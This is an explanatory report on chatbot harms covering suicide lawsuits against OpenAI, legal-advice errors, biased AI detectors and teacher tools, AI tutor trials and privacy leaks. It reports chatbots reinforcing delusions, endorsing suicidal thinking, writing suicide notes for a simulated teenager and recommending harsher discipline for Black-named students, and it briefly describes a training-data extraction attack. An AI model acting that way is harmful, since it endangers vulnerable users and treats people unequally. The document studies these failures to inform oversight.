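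Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge brought their case together with others, 12 in total by most accounts and 13 according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, that it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking, and that it gave people information about how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight of the cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involve minors, so protections limited to children would not have covered most of these cases.

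One of the coordinated suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who murdered his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then killed himself. The executor of her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". A separate suit involving Soelberg's estate alleges that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI tried and failed to stop the family's suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

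Coordinating the cases lets one judge manage their shared evidence and legal questions, but it is not a judgment about who is right. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft in August 2026. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, it is still an open question whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

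On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI. Many of their claims resemble those that states had just settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

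### What developers changed

OpenAI's main response was an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, prepared with more than 170 clinicians. The company also expanded access to crisis lines, began routing sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It tested the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type, which software then graded:

| Type of conversation | Satisfactory answers, earlier GPT-5 | Satisfactory answers, updated GPT-5 |
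|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

These scores come from cases OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly, so they don't describe ordinary conversations. They also exaggerate the improvement, since a new model will usually look better on questions selected for the old one's failures. Clinicians who compared answers about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, where its safeguards had been weakest. In 2026 it added summaries that carry safety information from one conversation to the next, and reported 39% better performance on suicide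 and self-harm cases.

The hand-off to humans has changed more slowly. According to *Helping people when they need it most*, in August 2025 OpenAI's reviewers examined conversations in which users planned to harm others. The chatbot gave suicidal users the number of a crisis line (988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom), and the company did not alert the police, citing privacy.

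In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets users name someone who agrees to be told if the user seems to be in danger. When the system detects talk of self-harm, it encourages the user to contact that person, and a small trained team reviews the situation. If the team sees a serious concern, it sends the contact a short message with no details of the chat. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert at Johns Hopkins University, called the feature a small step in the right direction. Users can avoid it by opening another account, and someone whose chosen contact declines may feel worse. Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the conversation. OpenAI did not tell NPR how many people had signed up.

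Wilcox's proposal would need a large staff. Spending five minutes a week on each of the 1.35 million users in OpenAI's estimate would take 112,500 hours a week, or about 2,800 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read. More review would also mean more strangers reading people's most private conversations.

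### What outside tests found

Before the update, researchers publishing in *Psychiatric Services* asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions about suicide. All three generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still lead to harm (Associated Press (2025)). After the update, the MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. This supports the company's claim of improvement, although simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues.

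Tests of products for children have had worse results. In 2025, outside testers posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. It often gave them a crisis line number, but it also wrote three suicide notes for one invented girl, addressed to her parents, siblings and friends (PBS). OpenAI has since launched ChatGPT for Teens. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk" after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Guardrails did not work as OpenAI had advertised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*), and the product's suicide safeguards failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

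These failures are compatible with the rising scores in OpenAI's own tests, because a model can give better answers on average while the product around it fails to send an alert. A test of the model's answers alone would not detect that failure. Testers who pose as teenagers can find such faults, but they can't show how often real teenagers encounter them.

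## What happens when people without a lawyer rely on a chatbot?

People without a lawyer use chatbots to find out what the law says, write court papers and decide what to do next. In US federal courts, plaintiffs representing themselves brought 11.3% of civil cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% after it, according to Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, which leaves out prisoners' petitions. ("Pro se" is the American legal term for representing oneself.)

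### Why law is hard for a chatbot

Like voting rules, many laws vary by place and change over time. A chatbot may also cite a real case for something the court never decided, and a reader who checks only that the case exists will not notice the error. Some mistakes are permanent. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* that a migrant who misses a deadline in deportation proceedings may be unable to undo the result.

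Even products built for lawyers make such mistakes. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 202 legal questions in spring 2024. Each one searches a legal publisher's database before answering.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | False or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
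| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

Westlaw's product cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral on a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. All three products still made fewer false statements than GPT-4 did without a search tool. LexisNexis has since released a new version, so these rates are a poor guide to how its product performs today.

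A newer test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models from the first half of 2026 on 413 research questions, with tools for searching the web and case law. An answer passed only if it met every requirement set by practising lawyers and its sources checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, or 8.7% without the search tools. It earned about 85% of the available marks, so many of its failing answers were largely right but left out something the lawyers considered necessary. Family law was the weakest subject, with an average pass rate of 14.9%.

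Because the grading was stricter, these scores can't show whether legal answers have improved since 2024. The questions also came from lawyers, who know which facts matter. A tenant or a debtor may leave those facts out, much as Bean's participants left out symptoms.

### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, usually fake citations. It listed 2,199 decisions on 16 October 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, analysed a copy from a few days earlier that contained 1,492 American decisions. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

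The 59% doesn't show that self-represented people make this mistake more often than lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. The database also misses every fake citation that went unnoticed, and those may be most common where neither side has a lawyer to check them.

Two rulings from November 2025 show how differently courts can punish lawyers and people without one. William and Ronda McNae, who were representing themselves against an insurance company, filed a document with an invented case and an invented legal rule. A federal court in Washington State struck out the filing and fined them $100. The next day, a federal court in Colorado imposed a $3,000 fine over a lawyer's filing that cited four invented cases and misrepresented four others. It later added $25,000 in costs.

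By Vaquill's count, the American lawyers whom courts ordered to pay owed a median of $3,000 and at most $110,204. Courts can also suspend a lawyer. The McNaes and people like them can lose more than a small fine, because a judge who strikes out a filing also throws out the argument in it. For someone fighting a foreclosure, that argument may have been the only defence.

### Foreclosure, immigration, debt and benefits

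In most American states, anyone may give general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. Escher and colleagues used this boundary to audit 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. They collected 65 court decisions about unlicensed advisers in immigration, foreclosure, bankruptcy, family law and personal injury, and rewrote each as a user's story followed by three requests. In a foreclosure case, for example, the user might ask which documents to file and then ask for help writing them. They ran each conversation six times with each model, including the user's state in three of the runs. Another AI model classified the 26,910 answers using criteria based on the judges' reasoning.

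Overall, 58.4% of the answers contained legal advice, with rates from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models gave legal advice more often. In January 2026 Anthropic rewrote the document that sets out how Claude should behave and dropped an instruction to avoid giving legal advice. The rate for Claude Fable 5, released that June, was 35.6 percentage points higher than for the older Claude Haiku 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways. Most answers (81%) suggested a lawyer or a legal aid organisation, but nearly every model did this less often after the user's first message.

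The 58.4% figure measures how often chatbots gave advice, not how often that advice was wrong. In one foreclosure case, offering a template or naming a relevant precedent was enough to count as advice, whether or not it was sound. Someone who wants chatbots to help people without lawyers could see the figure as good news.

Escher and colleagues asked four lawyers to judge the quality of ten conversations each. The foreclosure specialist objected that chatbots explained how to stop a forced sale, for instance by filing for bankruptcy, without asking about the owners' finances. Some owners would do better to use the time to sell the house themselves. In immigration cases, chatbots listed too few documents, and the authorities might reject or deny an application that followed the list. One model suggested that an injured person threaten to report an insurer to the regulator, which a lawyer warned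 might count as extortion. The lawyers approved of some things, such as lists of places to get help.

The sample was small, and the lawyers measured the chatbots against proper legal service, which many people in these situations could not have afforded. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, so real users might get better or worse answers.

The audit did not cover eviction or welfare benefits. The known failures there are individual cases, which don't give an error rate. MyCity gave landlords wrong advice about tenants on rental assistance. Charlotin's database includes a November 2025 Quebec dispute with the minister responsible for social assistance, in which a self-represented person relied on AI material that cited a repealed law. It also lists warnings to self-represented people in disputes with mortgage companies.

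### Who else can read the conversation

In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, decided that neither covered a defendant's conversations with Claude.

Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out possible defences after learning that he was under investigation. The FBI later seized 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents because Claude is not a lawyer and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' conversations and disclose them to authorities. Heppner's lawyers had also not told him to use Claude. If they had,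 Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. The claim that the documents were protected as legal work product similarly failed because Heppner had acted on his own.

Under that reasoning, people without a lawyer are in the worst position, because they have nobody to give the instruction that might protect them. But a 2021 decision from Rakoff's own district, *Shih v. Petal Card*, protected material that a litigant had prepared without a lawyer's direction, and Rakoff openly disagreed with it. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*, a ruling in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, issued the same day as Rakoff's, also reached the opposite conclusion on AI-generated material. The law firm Venable, in *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), argues that Rakoff applied ordinary principles and did not hold that using AI automatically forfeits privilege.

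Until higher courts settle the question, it is risky to tell a chatbot anything that could help the other side. Yet Escher and colleagues found that several models prompted users to say whether they or a relative had ever been deported, and one prompted them for details of arrests and overstayed visas. A lawyer who asks these questions must keep the answers confidential, but a chatbot company has no such professional duty.

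### Compared with no help at all

The main argument for legal chatbots is that many people can't afford a lawyer, so it is often fairer to compare a chatbot with no help at all. Some scholars want to relax the rules on unlicensed practice for this reason. They have reason to question whom the rules serve. Even Escher and colleagues, who favour enforcing the rules, cite research showing that complaints come more often from lawyers than from consumers, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries to consumers in a year.

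Court records provide partial evidence. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. The table shows the outcomes of self-represented people's cases that ended within 180 days of filing.

| Outcome | Per quarter, before ChatGPT | Per quarter, by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases ended | About 2,000 | Over 4,000 |
| Dismissed by a judge | About 1,200 | Over 2,500 |
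| Settled | About 390 | Over 900 |

The proportions of each outcome changed little, and self-represented people still won outright less than 1% of the time. If chatbots caused the whole increase, about 500 more people a quarter reached a settlement and about 1,300 more had a case dismissed. Whether this did more good than harm depends on how much the settlements were worth and on the time, worry and $405 filing fees that went into the dismissed cases.

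Cohen-Sasson tried to identify complaints written with AI in civil rights and certain other cases by flagging those whose vocabulary and sentence patterns resembled AI writing. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, even though the flagged complaints contained more legal citations. The two groups' win rates did not differ significantly. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may have given people "access to drafting" but not to a remedy.

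AI may have allowed people with weaker claims to sue, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't prove that it made anyone's case worse. Some of these people may also value having been heard. It's unclear whether the poorest people gained most. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that chatbots caused the surge, pointing instead to rising household debt and to federal agencies that stopped bringing cases on behalf of consumers. It also objects to Shah and Levy's emphasis on the burden on courts, where self-represented people's cases generated 158% more docket entries in their first 180 days by mid-2025 than before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy's concern about strain on a system that everyone shares fits the public-risk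 framing, while the Georgetown response takes the social-justice view and focuses on why people had to go to court alone. Both concerns can be valid, since slower courts also hurt people without lawyers.

The studies are least informative about people who have been sued. A plaintiff can decide not to file, but a tenant facing eviction or a borrower sued by a debt collector has no such choice and may lose automatically by failing to respond. For them, even a mediocre chatbot could be much better than nothing if it prompts them to reply on time. Most such cases go to state courts, which Shah and Levy did not study.

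Some people who might otherwise rely on a chatbot can get help from a person instead. In appeals over social-security benefits, specialists who charge capped fees handle most claims. The share of people representing themselves in these appeals fell from 6.4% to 4.0% while rising in most other kinds of case, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). People seem less inclined to represent themselves when they can get affordable human help.

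Escher and colleagues see more promise in narrow tools than in general chatbots. They cite pilots that help people clear old criminal records, a task with an obvious goal and a simple procedure. But they do not report outcomes for the people who used these tools, so the case for legal-aid chatbots still rests mainly on how well the task suits the technology.

### What the DoNotPay case requires

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC's order, made final in early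 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

The order binds only DoNotPay, but any company that makes the same claim without testing it risks the same charge. A high score on the bar exam would be weak support for such a claim, just as medical exam scores poorly predicted how people fared with a chatbot's help. The order also leaves a large gap because it restricts what a company says about its product. A developer can avoid the charge by never calling its chatbot a lawyer, even if the chatbot drafts court papers.

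In a pending lawsuit, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool" and so cannot practise law. If the court agrees, people who lose a case because of a chatbot's advice will need another legal ground for a claim, such as negligent misrepresentation, which Jake Moffatt proved against Air Canada.

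## Do chatbots widen gaps between students?

AI in schools can harm some students more than others in three ways. A teacher may wrongly accuse a student of submitting a chatbot's work, an AI assistant may lead a teacher to treat some students worse, and some students may learn less than their classmates from the same AI tutor. An AI tutor can widen the gap between strong and weak students even if it raises the average score.

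### How AI detectors work

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Two thirds of American teachers used them regularly in 2024, according to a survey cited in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026).

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, describe three kinds:

- Token-statistics detectors run the essay through a language model and measure how predictable each word is, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human writing.
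- Zero-shot detectors also start from a language model's probabilities but use them in more elaborate ways, for example by comparing the probabilities that two models give.
- Classifiers learn the difference from large collections of human and AI-written text.

Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can show a teacher the copied source, an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, so neither the teacher nor the student has anything to check the verdict against.

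Predictable wording is poor evidence that a student writing in a second language has cheated, because learners often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors popular at the time in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). The detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, but they wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. According to Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), 89 of the 91 essays were each flagged by at least one detector.

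The two sets of essays differed in topic and in the age of the writers, so language background may not explain the whole gap. But when the researchers had ChatGPT revise the TOEFL essays to use more native-sounding words, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Learners could therefore avoid a false accusation of using AI by having ChatGPT revise their own writing.

### What newer tests of detectors found

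Park and colleagues tested 13 openly available AI-text detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. An editing company that employs one of the researchers supplied each manuscript in two versions, before and after a native speaker edited it. The table covers documents from 2018 to 2022. Almost all of them predate ChatGPT, so nearly every document flagged as AI-written was flagged by mistake.

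| Detector | Kind | Wrongly flagged, original | Wrongly flagged, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | Classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same editing made MAGE less likely to flag the writing as AI-generated and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to, which suggests that both respond partly to style. Binoculars did very well, but a detector can keep false flags low by rarely flagging anything, and a test on human writing alone can't show how much AI text it would miss.

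A 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas, summarised in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), checked how often detectors flag human text as AI text and how often they miss AI text. Open detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. When at most one false flag per 200 human texts was allowed, only one commercial product could still detect AI writing. The same summary reports that a 2026 study of 16 systems again found more flags on English learners' essays. The best detectors are therefore much better than those of 2023, but a student's risk of being wrongly flagged depends heavily on which one the school uses.

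The evidence on other groups is more limited. Chambers and Kelley ran about 33,000 Reddit posts, each cut to 300 words, through a detector from 2019. It flagged 1.7% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.2% of posts from general forums. The difference was statistically significant, but the detector was old and the researchers had to infer who was autistic from where people posted.

In a 2023 survey, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey doesn't show whether a detector or a teacher's own suspicion prompted the accusations.

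### False accusations in one class

Suppose the 30 students in a class each write eight essays in a year without using AI. Suppose also that an AI detector wrongly flags 1% of essays by fluent writers and 5% of essays by English learners. These rates are invented.

| | Fluent writers | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 24 | 6 |
| Essays in a year | 192 | 48 |
| Expected false flags | 1.9 | 2.4 |
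| Chance that a given student gets at least one | 8% | 34% |

English learners make up a fifth of the class but receive more than half of the false flags, even though the detector classifies about 98% of all essays correctly.

The last row was calculated as if one false flag did not make another more likely. In practice, a student whose plain style triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again. Fewer students would then receive false flags, but some would receive several, and a teacher might mistake the repeated flags for proof of cheating.

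A stricter setting helps but doesn't solve the problem. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of essays from both groups, a school of 1,000 honest students each writing eight essays a year would still get 40 false flags annually. How much harm these do depends on whether the school treats a flag as a reason to talk to the student or to punish them.

### When a teacher's AI assistant sees a name

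Teachers also use AI assistants to plan lessons, write feedback and decide how to handle disruptive students. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed four of these assistants, from Google, Khan Academy, Curipod and MagicSchool, and rated the category a "Moderate Risk" overall, but found real benefits for teachers.

In one test, testers asked the Google and MagicSchool tools for plans to manage a student's behaviour, changing only the student's name between requests. "Annie" tended to get strategies for calming the situation, "Lakeesha" tended to get "immediate" responses, and plans for "Kareem" were short on specifics (Education Week, 2025). Overall, the tools recommended more punitive measures for students whose names suggested they were Black, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025).

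Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* reports that the companies said they could not recreate the findings. That is a weak rebuttal unless they ran a similar number of prompts, because Common Sense Media found a pattern across many tests and a few attempts could easily miss it. A teacher is even less likely to notice it, since a teacher who asks for a plan for Lakeesha never sees the plan Annie would have got. However, the students were invented, so the test can't show how often teachers followed such plans or whether any child was punished more harshly.

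American schools write individual plans, known as IEPs and 504 plans, that set out the support a student with a disability will receive. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to generate these plans with AI, because a good plan draws on several sources over a long period and the assistant has only limited information. Even an assistant that ignored the disability label could harm these students more than others, because they depend on the plan for support.

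A name-swap test can reveal unequal treatment by the model, but researchers need real classes to find out whether students learn less. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching, which found that it can undermine learning. Students felt less motivated and found the AI-assisted classes less interesting. This is evidence about the quality of teaching in general, though students without a tutor at home may find it hardest to make up for a dull lesson. (Whether chatbots answer students worse when they write in non-native English is a separate question.)

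### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 found a substantial gain, a small gain and a loss. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers built maths lessons around Gemini's tutoring feature and pupils used it in pairs. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a trial in Tennessee of maths practice on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covers an assistant at the University of Maryland that answered questions from course materials.

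All three report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in maths | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Researchers randomised | Classrooms | Grades within schools | Instructors |
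| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| Use of the AI | 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours | Median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Average effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

Estimates from the Sierra Leone trial imply that a pupil who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD over eight weeks of lessons with Gemini, while a pupil who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The gap between them therefore widened by nearly 0.4 SD. The overall gain came entirely from grade 8. Grade 7 did slightly worse with Gemini than without it, though only 16 of the 48 classrooms were in grade 7. The trial found no clear difference in benefit between girls and boys or between stronger and weaker readers.

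Gemini may also have narrowed the gap between pupils in Sierra Leone and those in richer countries, even as it widened the gap between classmates. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, so an average gain there could help its pupils catch up.

The Tennessee programme was only for pupils who were behind, so any gain would tend to bring them closer to the rest of their grade. They started about two thirds of a standard deviation below average. Compared with the usual remedial sessions, a year of the programme closed roughly a tenth of that gap. Oreopoulos and Low found no significant differences in effect by pupils' background or starting level, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate ones.

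The AI tutor probably contributed little to the gains. They were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, and the median pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan emphasises a larger estimate, 0.14 SD, for pupils who took part for a full year. That estimate may be too high because it assumes that pupils kept no benefit after leaving the remedial sessions.

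Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for "a keen, engaged student" but that most students don't use it that way. If schools gave every student the same tutor, the keen ones might pull further ahead.

The Maryland result looks like the worst for equality, because estimated losses were more than twice as large among students who were the first in their family to attend university. But the average loss is doubtful. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that such a large effect is implausible when so few students used the assistant. If the 15% who used it accounted for the whole drop, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, which would take a typical student almost to the bottom of the class.

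The assistant might have affected students who never opened it, for example if its arrival encouraged them to use other AI tools. With only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could also have had a large effect on the results. The estimated loss across all courses was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the comparison between groups of students is at least as uncertain. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Maryland's provost said the university had no clear findings. The university has put off a wider release.

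The Maryland trial also provides little evidence about AI designed to teach, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying one. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), 7,200 students learned more on average when their instructors designed the AI tools.

### Would withholding the tools be fairer?

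Defenders of AI tutors argue that keeping them out of schools would also be unequal. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student a year, compared with about $15 for the Tennessee programme. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. If a school refuses to provide an AI tutor, families with money can still buy one or hire a person, while other students go without. The levelling-down objection applies in Sierra Leone, where withholding Gemini would have denied the stronger pupils a large gain without helping most of the weaker ones.

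This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that access alone makes schools more equal. Oreopoulos and Low cite research in which advantaged families were more likely to take up optional educational resources. Even scheduled sessions may not be enough. LA School Report found that students in one district used an AI tutoring programme for an average of two minutes a week, and students in another for five, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions. The team behind the Sierra Leone trial writes that larger gains for pupils who start behind "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities".

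Critics can therefore accept the tools and ask schools to put more effort into helping the students who benefit least. One option is a tutor that is easier to talk to, such as Goblins, a maths tutor used in Arizona that speaks Spanish and six other languages. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Goblins seemed to engage English learners and students with disabilities. Students who used it more had higher scores, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

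Schools can also combine the software with human tutors. Branstetter, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) tested this with 635 students in grades 5 to 8, all of whom had an AI tutor. Human tutors approached the students with below-median test scores, while the others had to ask for help. The researchers chose this design because early evidence suggested that weaker students gain more from human support. It costs more than software alone, but it doesn't rely on struggling students to ask for help.

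## How do chatbot users lose their privacy, and who is hurt most?

Someone who confides in a chatbot for months usually leaves a written record on a company's servers. Companies have trained models on such records, search engines have indexed them, badly secured apps have exposed them, and courts have ordered their release. Each has affected thousands or millions of conversations. Researchers have also recovered personal data that models had memorised and inferred private traits from ordinary text, though mainly in experiments.

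### Chats kept for training

Chatbot users most commonly lose their privacy when developers deliberately use their chats as training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the privacy policies of six developers and concluded that all six trained on users' chats by default, although it marked one policy as not specifying this. Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots still did so in September 2026.

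Anthropic was the last of the six to switch, in August 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the change as letting users "opt in", while the policy study counts it as opt-out. Existing users saw a notice with the sharing switch already on, so anyone who accepted the new terms without turning it off agreed to share their chats.

Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if users share them, compared with 30 days if they opt out. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for three years, disconnected from the user's account. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, reports that companies can keep users' feedback for three to ten years even if users delete their accounts. The longer a company stores this data, the longer a breach, a court order or a sale can expose it.

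Developers typically leave business customers' data out of training, so a law firm's questions to a chatbot have more protection by default than those of a person who uses the same model because they can't afford a lawyer. A personal subscription does not always provide this protection. Anthropic's change applies to its paid Pro and Max plans, and OpenAI's default covers its paid Plus plan.

Training a chatbot on users' chats can expose their secrets if reviewers read the chats along the way or the finished model repeats them, though training doesn't in itself show those secrets to anyone.

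### Shared links and insecure apps

In July 2025, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some about addiction, abuse and mental health. The users had created a link to the chat and ticked a box that made it discoverable, but many probably expected only a friend to read it. OpenAI removed the option within days. In August, Forbes found that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok. Grok's share button published the conversation as a web page without warning users that search engines could find it.

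Chatbot users can lose their privacy when companies fail to secure stored chats. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found an open DeepSeek database that held more than a million log entries, including chat histories. A year later, 404 Media reported that a researcher had gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that runs on several large developers' models, because the app's maker had set up its database incorrectly. The model developers had not leaked anything, so a user who checked only their privacy policies would have missed the risk.

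In both cases, the people known to have found the data were researchers who reported it. This neither shows nor rules out that criminals had copied it. In September 2026, Barrett reported a newer kind of leak, in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) exposed ChatGPT users' images.

### Chats demanded in lawsuits

A user can lose control of a conversation through a lawsuit that has nothing to do with them. In May 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. This duty ended for new conversations that September, although *Position* describes it as indefinite. In January 2026, a judge upheld another order requiring OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

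Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, that several months of detailed chats can identify a person even with names removed. However, the 20 million conversations went to lawyers under court supervision, which exposed them much less than publication would have.

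Investigators also seek the chats of particular people, as they did with Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude. Such requests affect far fewer users, but the consequences can include prison.

### What a model remembers, and what it can guess

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, some of it copied exactly from its training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. About 17% of the outputs they examined contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

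The verified passages came from the public web, so the experiment did not show that a model would repeat a user's private chat. Models also memorise text that appears many times far more readily than text that appears once, so a phone number copied across dozens of websites is at greater risk than a confession that appears once. However, outsiders can't easily check what a company's model has retained from chats, because they don't have the chats to compare with its output.

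A model can infer personal details about people whose data it has never seen before. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer mentioned waiting to make a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model correctly inferred the city. Private chats may reveal more than these public comments because they are often longer and more intimate.

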